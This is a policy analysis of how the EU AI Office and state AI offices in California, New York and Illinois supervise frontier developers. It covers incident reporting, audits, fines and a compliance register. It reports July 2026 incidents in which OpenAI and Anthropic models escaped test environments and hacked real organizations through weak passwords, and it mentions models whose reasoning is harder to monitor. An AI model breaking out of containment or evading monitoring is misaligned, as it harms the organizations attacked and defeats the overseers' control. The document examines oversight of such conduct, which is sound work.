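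The incidents of July 2026 came just before that change. Soon after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly given the models access to the real internet, and that they got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

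OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission, according to a Reuters story in The Financial Express. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that the companies had briefed it privately before the incidents became public.

This apparent success is weak evidence for informal supervision. The Act already required providers to report serious incidents, the companies were about to publish the news themselves, and the Commission would be able to fine them within days. It later turned out that the Commission had not heard about everything.

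### What a company gains by signing the code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required.

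In its guidelines, the Commission says it will place more trust in signatories. According to Christoph, companies that do not sign can expect more information requests and will have to answer in more detail. Signing therefore reduces the work of proving compliance but does not lower the standard.

Meta should be the clearest test of this policy, but there is no public evidence that the Commission has treated it more strictly. The Commission did not name the companies that received its first requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many went to Meta. Christoph argued that the difference in treatment would encourage other companies to sign if they could see it. So far they cannot, which weakens the incentive. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two providers that have faced the most public questioning, both signed the code. Signing seems to matter for routine supervision, but both companies still faced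 questions after the July incidents.

### The first requests

The office sent its first formal requests for information less than a month after it gained the power to do so. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and Mätzler to 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a provider into thinking a reply is optional. A company does not have to answer a "simple" request when the office is supervising AI systems (finished products such as chatbots). But Article 101 lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

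Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one of which concerned safety and security and went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission asked recipients how they protected their models, used outside experts to test them, and monitored them once they were on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions covered whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of.

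The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the office's informal talks on compliance. The Commission told them to provide the summaries and explain how they complied with EU copyright law. Some press reports conflate the two sets and describe all 30 or more companies as answering questions about safety.

The office probably chose these companies because the breach was easy to see, since anyone can check whether a company has published a summary. The companies had also ignored the chance to explain themselves informally, and a binding request was the mildest formal step available. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the Commission had already held close talks with them, so those providers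 benefited slightly from talking to the office early. In November, however, she said the safety questions had gone to all the main AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with her earlier account unless she meant different requests.

By 9 November all the companies had answered the August questions on safety, and the office was studying their answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Commission has not published the answers.

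### The questions about the July incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the July incidents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, relaying an October report by Euronews. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

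Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, even an honest reply would be incomplete, because a company cannot disclose an incident it has not noticed, even under threat of a fine.

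The Commission had the replies by 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. At that point, it had not announced any evaluation, binding commitment, corrective measure or fine.

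### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

A formal case would face a legal problem, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say the Act therefore does not cover the July incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this reading because it covers risks from developing an advanced model as well as from selling it. Virkkunen also says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48.

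The Commission seems to have the better argument about models that were already on sale. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, the company's flagship. A test of a flagship product is hard to describe as pre-release research. The exemption is a more serious obstacle for the other model, which was unreleased. A court defeat over unreleased models would be a serious setback, since they are usually a developer's newest and least understood.

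The office also has weaker inspection powers over models than over some products built on them. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, lets it inspect premises and interview people when it supervises an AI system, such as a chatbot, built by the same company as the underlying model. Mondaq mentions no such power over models. An inspector investigating a model would therefore have to rely on documents and access to the model. Neither would necessarily expose a badly configured test environment like the one in Anthropic's case, because the fault lay in the computers around the model.

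### The staff

Published counts of the office's staff differ. Agence Europe's figures are from June 2026, while Stan's figure and those in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) are from the last days of July.

| Source | Whole office | Staff on safety or enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Agence Europe, by 9 June | 140 | 40 on AI safety |
| Stan, 28 July | – | 36 in the evaluation unit |
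| Soares, 30 July | 145 | 38 in the AI safety team, 34 in regulation and compliance |

The counts probably differ because people joined and left, and because the sources did not all cover the same teams. Soares got her figures from a Commission official, so 38 is the best recent estimate of how many people work on the most capable models.

The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for the new enforcement work, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The Digital Omnibus has also given the office more work, including supervising AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

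A small staff makes it harder to check what companies claim, and an office can fine a company for a false answer only if it finds out that the answer is false. In November, the groups Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example by checking how much computing power a company used.

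### Reports from outsiders and insiders

The office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for "downstream providers", the businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own products. Article 89 also gives downstream providers the right to complain. For example, a firm that builds a medical assistant on a developer's model might find that the documentation left out a known weakness. The firm can report this to the office, which may then demand an explanation from the developer. A well-supported complaint can give the office grounds to open an inquiry, according to Mondaq, but it does not establish that anyone broke the law.

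Downstream providers have the technical knowledge to spot a fault and a commercial reason to want it fixed, but they may hesitate to report a supplier they cannot easily replace. An organization attacked by an escaped model could complain under Article 89 only if it also built on that model, so some victims would have to use another channel.

Whistleblowers could fill the largest gap in the office's knowledge by telling it about incidents that companies have not reported. But the leading American developers employ most of their staff outside Europe, where EU protection against retaliation would probably do little for them. The whistleblower tool is likely to be more useful to staff in the companies' European offices, but they may know less about how the models are trained and tested.

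### Should the office act early or talk first?

In a letter sent before August, researchers and campaign organizations urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

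Christoph supports this view with the example of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. It imposed no fines in the first year, but Christoph says companies began to take the rules more seriously once they saw it asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. This is plausible, though he offers no measure of how their behavior changed. The example also suggests that enforcement will be slow, since the Commission did not fine X until December 2025, two years after opening the case.

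The Commission told Soares that it intended to continue a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Starting with dialogue is reasonable because the office has few staff and a rushed case could fail in court over the research exemption. A formal case could also make companies more guarded. A binding commitment to rebuild a test environment could make people safer sooner than a fine that is litigated for years.

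The office sent formal requests within weeks, which should satisfy part of Touzet's demand, but so far it has not published most of the recipients' names or any of the answers. Some secrecy protects trade secrets and security, but that reason does not apply to the companies that failed to publish a training summary, because the failure is already public. Naming them would have little downside for the office and would show other companies that it notices such failures.

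An evaluation under Article 92 would probably be a better next step than a fine. The Commission would not have to prove negligence, and it would learn whether its right of access works in practice. The condition for an evaluation is insufficient information. Virkkunen's complaint that she lacks a full picture suggests that this condition may already be met, unless the November replies changed that. An evaluation would not answer every question about the July incidents, but it would give the office evidence that did not come from the companies.

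Virkkunen's statements have been bolder than the Commission's actions. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said in October that companies' warnings about their own models might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also said that competition could push companies to release products without enough testing. Companies will notice if the Commission never uses its power under Article 93 to act on these concerns.

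### Pressure from Washington

President Trump regularly accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, he said the EU was "robbing" American companies and would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg reported that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions further.

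It is hard to tell whether this pressure has slowed the AI Office. More than four months after the July incidents, the Commission had opened no formal case. Fear of retaliation could explain this, but a careful investigator would also have waited for the companies' latest answers, which arrived only on 24 November. The detailed questions of 6 November went out three days after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, but this is weak evidence that the result mattered, because Euronews had already reported formal requests to both companies in October.

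The Commission can answer the charge of unfair treatment better than it could in some earlier disputes. Chinese companies also received requests in August, and American authorities are investigating the same two developers over the same kind of incident. Virkkunen herself has mentioned the US state inquiries.

The more serious danger is that the White House could ask developers to keep their models from the AI Office, as it reportedly did with AISI. A developer that agreed would risk much more in the EU than in the UK, because the Commission can fine it based on its worldwide sales for refusing access under Article 92. It might still refuse access if the US government ordered it to. The Commission would then have to decide whether to fine a company for obeying its own government, or to keep the model out of a market of about 450 million people.

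## State AI offices in California, New York and Illinois

The European Commission both collects information from AI developers and punishes them. California, New York and Illinois divide those jobs. In each state, developers report to one office, and any large penalty requires the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, to go to court. The states differ in what the office can do on its own and in whether the attorney general sees the reports.

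The three laws cover nearly the same companies. A frontier developer is a company that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The laws also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

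The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, whose final text is in *A. 9449*; and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
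| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration and fees | None | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the receiving office can fine | Nothing | $1,000 a day for registration failures | $1,000 a day for registration failures |
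| Most a court can award the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### What California developers must publish

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and explain the reasons for the change within 30 days.

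Developers had already promised in Seoul to publish frameworks like these, but no public office could punish a company for ignoring its own framework until California gave its attorney general that power.

A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Under this rule, Google could not have waited three weeks to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro unless it showed that the "experimental" release was mainly meant to develop or evaluate the model. The law exempts such releases.

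Companies can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Unlike the FTC's deception rule, the ban as written is not tied to customers, so it should be easier to use when the people at risk never bought anything from the company.

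### What they must report in confidence

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but that authority may be the police rather than the office.

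The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a developer's newest model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would probably have nothing to report. A report made after someone was hurt would come too late for the emergency office to warn anyone.

The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

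The Hugging Face attack shows how much this definition leaves out. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so OpenAI probably had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that met the last condition. California still cited the attack in its lawsuit against OpenAI. New York and Illinois copied California's definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several of the law's definitions each year, but not to this one.

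### An office with less than the power to persuade

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives from developers, and it may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not authorize it to demand documents, question developers or inspect anything, and does not give it the task of making recommendations. Its annual report must combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names, so the office cannot use the report to put public pressure on a particular developer.

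This makes it weaker than a persuasion-only office such as the NTSB, because it can read only what a developer chose to send.

The attorney general handles enforcement but is only loosely connected to the office. The office does not have to forward an incident report, and it must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before it does. The clause on forwarding does not mention the quarterly summaries of internal risk. The office also cannot easily tell a developer that has had no incidents from one that has failed to report them, and it would need to do so before it could alert a prosecutor.

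The arrangement makes more sense if the aim is to respond to emergencies. An office that coordinates hospitals, utilities and police could use an early warning of a dangerous model much as British ministers used AISI's results on Mythos. Developers may also tell the office more because it cannot punish them, although their lawyers will know that the report may reach the attorney general.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, takes a more hopeful view of SB 53. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. The law's text provides more clearly for that trust than for the verification. The report itself concludes that California still needs a stronger system for assessing models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.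 Some of its contributors have since joined the organizations concerned, including one who went to the Office of Emergency Services and another who went to Anthropic.

### Whistleblowers

The office cannot search for hidden breaches, so an employee may have to reveal them. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report.

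Large developers must also run an internal channel where employees can make reports anonymously. They must update the reporting employee every month on the investigation and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, excluding any the employee has accused.

Covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a test environment is open to the internet may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of the law, but a dangerous setup is not always illegal.

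California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous channel for employee reports, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California. Illinois does add its emergency agency to the officials an employee can tell. New York's final law contains no whistleblower protections. According to the law firm Jones Walker, an earlier version did.

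### The first year of SB 53

The law's record is hard for the public to assess because the law exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblower reports from public records requests. It also doesn't require the emergency office or the attorney general to produce annual figures before 1 January 2027, so it required no public count of the reports that arrived in 2026.

The best-known alleged breach came to light because it concerned public documents. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving or sabotaging its developer. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them and so breaking SB 53.

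OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

Under SB 53, a court could decide whether OpenAI followed its framework. A year earlier, the dispute would have been only about whether the company had kept a promise. The law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading would not automatically excuse the company.

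But nobody has to answer the question. The public can report incidents to the emergency office, but the law creates no similar channel for complaints that a company has ignored its framework. The attorney general alone decides whether to sue and does not have to give reasons for not acting on a complaint. A duty to respond, like the Transportation Secretary's duty to answer the NTSB, would at least have produced an official view of what OpenAI's framework required.

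### New York's office

New York's office will be better equipped. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to match California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and, Jones Walker notes, has a reputation for aggressive enforcement on cybersecurity.

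From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement must name the company's main owners and the people who will answer the office's questions. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

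This is much weaker than a licence. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* does not let the office refuse a properly completed statement because a model is dangerous. If a company fails to file or to correct false information, the office can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

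New York's funding model is more useful. Large developers each pay a proportional share, so the office should not have to compete with schools and roads for money. Canada's banking ombudsman is also funded by fees from the firms it deals with, which can make an office reluctant to offend them. New York reduces that risk by making the payment compulsory.

The office can also write rules, a power that Congress repeatedly declined to give the Office of Advocacy. California's emergency office has no comparable power. The office may consider rules that require developers to send it their frameworks, supply more information after an incident, or report and publish other information that would help safety. It could therefore ask about near misses that fall outside the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Developers would probably challenge an ambitious rule in court.

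New York's office also has a closer link to the prosecutor. It must consider sending incident reports and summaries of internal risk to the attorney general, and it can share them with other government bodies. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its summaries less often than every three months.

Little is publicly known about New York's progress in setting up the office. It had no name when Davis Polk described the law. The statute does not require the office to open before the day developers must have their statements on file. Before then, someone has to design the form and calculate each company's share of the costs. If that work is late, developers could start the year in breach through no fault of their own, and the office would have little reason to fine them. The first annual report is due in 2028.

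### Auditors in Illinois and California

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the law, incident reports go to both the state's emergency agency and the attorney general, who does not have to wait for the agency to pass them on.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent outside auditor every year to check whether the developer complies with the law's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

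The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can forbid note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviation, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

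Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. If officials ask for more, the law gives them access "subject to the redactions permitted". The developer makes those redactions, so the state may never see the most important passages unless it sues. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to obtain some.

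The auditor cannot punish anyone, and the emergency agency can only impose a $1,000-a-day fine over registration. Only the attorney general can act on a bad report. The audit still solves a problem that California has left open, because a prosecutor in Illinois will receive an outsider's account of every large developer each year, whether or not an employee comes forward.

The Illinois law lets the developer choose an auditor with "demonstrated competence", and nobody in the state approves the choice. A California law signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The criteria will cover expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review, and the agency must also write procedures for removing organizations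 that fail to meet them. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 does not require developers to use one of these organizations. Their main legal incentive to do so is that if someone later sues over harm from a developer's model, the court can consider that an audit met the state's standards, though this does not settle the case. Illinois will require audits but will not approve the auditors. A developer could meet the Illinois requirement by hiring an organization that California had approved, and would have a decent reason to, since the approval would make a favorable report more believable.

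An evaluator's independence will be hard to define. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and it relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Strictly banning such help would protect the evaluator's reputation, but a nonprofit may be unable to pay for the access it needs. SB 813 lets an organization accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but California will have to decide how to treat free credits.

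### Does a company have to comply three times?

Developers can fairly complain about having to report on the same risks to three states, but the laws overlap so much that the burden is smaller than it sounds. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The wording differs slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A document detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California, as well as Illinois, which follows California's wording.

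A company can also treat 72 hours as its deadline everywhere. It must still send incident reports to three states and register and pay fees in two of them, but these are modest tasks for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) suggests that the laws could become a national standard in practice.

The objection will become stronger if the states' rules diverge. New York's office can add requirements, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Lawmakers in California and Illinois evidently see the problem, since both states forbid their cities to make separate rules.

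### Small fines for large companies

Suppose a developer's framework requires an extra month of work before it releases a model, and the delay would cost $100 million. If the company skips the work, it has an even chance of getting caught. It would then pay a $1 million fine and lose $20 million in business from the bad publicity. In the compliance model from the first section, its expected loss is 0.5 × ($1 million + $20 million), or $10.5 million, of which the fine accounts for $500,000, so it skips the work. The fine would have to be about $180 million to change its decision. EU law allows a fine that high for a large enough company, but none of these states allows one for a single violation.

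The original New York bill would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but even those fines would not have been enough in this example.

The usual reply is that the attorney general can claim a separate penalty for each violation, and that a public lawsuit hurts a company more than the fine does. A suit can force the company to hand over internal documents, worry its customers and give other claimants useful evidence. This is plausible, but it means the penalty works mainly through publicity, and evidence from British finance suggests that publicity may have little effect when the victims have no dealings with the company.

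All three laws also limit their main penalties to large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but the attorney general cannot seek these fines if it does neither. A penalty that scaled with revenue would have spared small companies, as lawmakers wanted, without leaving those companies' duties unenforced.

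### Developers write the frameworks they must follow

Under all three laws, a developer can limit its obligations by promising little in its framework. The attorney general can punish a company for ignoring its framework but not for adopting a weak one that covers every required topic. An Illinois auditor will have the same difficulty, because the audit measures compliance with the law, which sets no maximum level of risk. A company that expects to fail to meet one of its own safeguards can also weaken the framework before releasing the model, and no office in any of the three states can block the release.

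The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives companies another reason to promise less. OpenAI faced an accusation because its framework was specific enough for outsiders to compare with what the company had done.

Supporters answer that the states do not yet know enough to write the standards themselves. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that acting too early could lock in bad policy, and that SB 53 produces the evidence for better rules later. Publishing the frameworks also puts some pressure on companies, since anyone can see when a company weakens its framework and read its explanation.

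This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on somebody using the evidence. California's emergency office receives much of the confidential information but cannot turn it into standards. New York's office is better placed to use the evidence, because it can write rules on reporting and must recommend changes to the law when it sees a need.

### Federal attempts to override the states

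In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to limit state regulation of AI. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States that do not comply also risk losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In August 2026, KPMG still described the future of the state laws as unclear. In November, *Trust but Verify* was advising California on how to implement SB 53, so the order had not displaced that law. Threatening a state's broadband money may work better than suing it, because the state can lose the money without a judge deciding whether its AI law is valid.

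The states have prepared for federal rules in different ways. California's emergency office can let developers report incidents under a federal standard at least as strict as its own. New York allows this too, but developers must send its office a copy of each report. Illinois accepts federal rules as a substitute only if those rules also require independent audits. California and New York may soon have to decide whether reporting to the president's AI task force qualifies.

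SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This exception is useful for classified work, but it could also let a federal agency use a contract to forbid a developer from telling California about certain risks, without any new law from Congress.

A federal statute, such as the FRONTIER Act before Congress, could settle the matter. Democrats are about to control both chambers, which will probably make it harder to pass a law that cancels the state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The companies may have mixed interests, since a single federal law would spare them three sets of paperwork but could also carry much larger fines.

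## Tracking developer compliance: what an AI safety office needs

California's emergency office receives reports it cannot check, AISI can test a model but cannot see how the developer trained it, and the European Commission learned of some incidents from the press. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves verification to journalists, whistleblowers and an attorney general who suspects a violation.

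To track compliance systematically, the office would follow seven steps: identify the developers, list what each must do, collect evidence, verify it, ask the developer to respond, publish a finding, and escalate the case or refer it to someone who can act. The order matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework as a list of obligations that is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". An audit, for example, is of little use until someone decides what the auditor should check.

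| Step | What any office can do | What investigative powers add | What enforcement powers add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify developers | List them from announcements and estimates | Demand training records from developers and cloud companies | Penalize a company that does not register |
| Keep a register | Record published duties and promises | Add internal rules that companies do not publish | Order a company to make a vague commitment precise |
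| Collect evidence | Read public documents, take tips, test released models | Demand logs, testimony and unreleased models | Fine a company for withholding them |
| Verify | Compare claims with public facts | Inspect records and question staff | Order an audit or a repeat test |
| Ask for an answer | Send a draft finding and invite a reply | Ask follow-up questions the company must answer | Punish silence |
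| Publish | Name the company and cite public evidence | Cite internal records, with secrets removed | Make the company correct a false claim |
| Escalate or refer | Go to ministers, a prosecutor or the press | Hand over a file of evidence | Order changes, fine the company or restrict a model |

An office that can only persuade can do nearly everything short of enforcement if it has strong investigative powers, much as the NTSB does. Without those powers, it has trouble as soon as it tries to collect evidence.

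### Finding the developers

The state laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and outsiders seldom know the exact figure. An office that can only persuade can estimate it from what a company has said about its chips and training time. But an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two could lead the office to misjudge whether the laws apply to a company. An office with investigative powers could ask the cloud provider for its billing records.

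A threshold based on computing power also misses companies that get strong results from less of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which researchers wrote for the governor, suggested other criteria. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, these include a model's capabilities, its number of commercial users and its level of risk. Applying them takes more judgment than counting operations, so the office should publish its list of covered companies with its reasons and let companies dispute them.

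### The compliance register

The register has one entry for each thing a developer must do or has said it will do. Each entry contains a testable statement, an owner (the person at the company who answers for it), a deadline, and the evidence that would show whether the statement is true. The entries below are examples with invented owners.

| Source | Checkable statement | Owner | Deadline | Evidence |
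|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company published its changed safety framework and gave reasons | Head of policy | 30 days after the change | Both versions and the internal approval date |
| SB 53 | The company published a transparency report for its new model | Head of product | Release day | A dated copy of the web page |
| White House Accord | An auditor with no stake in the company tested its controls | Chair of the board committee | None set; the office proposes one | The auditor's contract and full report |
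| The company's own framework | Only approved staff can copy the model's weights | Head of security | Checked every quarter | Access logs and the approved list |

The accord does not define "independent auditor", so the office has to propose a definition and ask the company to accept it. If the company refuses, the office can record that nobody can check the company's promise. The office should keep the original wording beside its own version, or it could gradually hold companies to promises they never made.

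The office can list developers' legal duties and voluntary promises in one register if it clearly labels which is which. The labels matter because a prosecutor can seldom act on a broken voluntary promise.

### Choices that look like measurements

Some decisions that affect safety are hard to record as duties. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when a tester makes one to find out whether the model can do the task, a refusal does not show whether it was unable or unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, as if the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice because it risks overstating the model's abilities rather than understating them, but a reader could easily mistake the resulting score for a plain measurement.

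OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on Astra's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developer intends. OpenAI could have learned more about the risk from further testing, but testing could not have determined how much risk was acceptable.

Martino Lena wants the EU AI Office to publish a taxonomy, a standard list of the points in a model's life where developers make such choices. Each developer would explain its choice at every point on the list. The office could compare the answers and question developers whose answers stood out, but it would not dictate what they chose.

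This would help with a problem that the state laws leave open, because a developer with a weak framework would have to explain its weak choices next to its competitors' stronger ones. An office that can only persuade could start the list now from public documents, as Martino Lena does with her examples. The main danger is that each company's lawyers will write the same careful paragraph under every heading. Staff would then need the authority to ask further questions and the expertise to know which ones to ask.

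### A score with a range

Suppose a developer has ten duties. The office verifies that it kept five and broke two, but cannot see from outside whether it kept the other three. If it broke all three, it complied with 5 of 10 duties, or 50 per cent. If it kept all three, it complied with 8 of 10, or 80 per cent. The honest score is therefore a range:

kept ÷ total ≤ compliance ≤ (kept + unseen) ÷ total

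The range is as wide as the share of duties the office cannot see, here 30 percentage points. Suppose the office obtains internal records on two of the three hidden duties and finds that the company kept one and broke the other. It now knows that the company kept six duties and broke three, with one still unseen, so compliance is between 60 and 70 per cent. With records on the last duty, the office could calculate a single figure.

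Counting the three unseen duties as failures would give a compliance rate of 5 out of 10, or 50 per cent. Excluding them would give 5 out of 7, or 71 per cent, but this assumes that companies comply as often in private as in public.

The hidden duties may also be the ones that matter most. If two of the three concern theft of the model and containment of its agents, and the office counts each of these as much as five ordinary duties, the total weight becomes 18. The company has certainly kept duties worth 5 and may have kept duties worth 16, so the range widens to between 28 and 89 per cent. The office then knows very little about overall compliance, however many duties it has checked.

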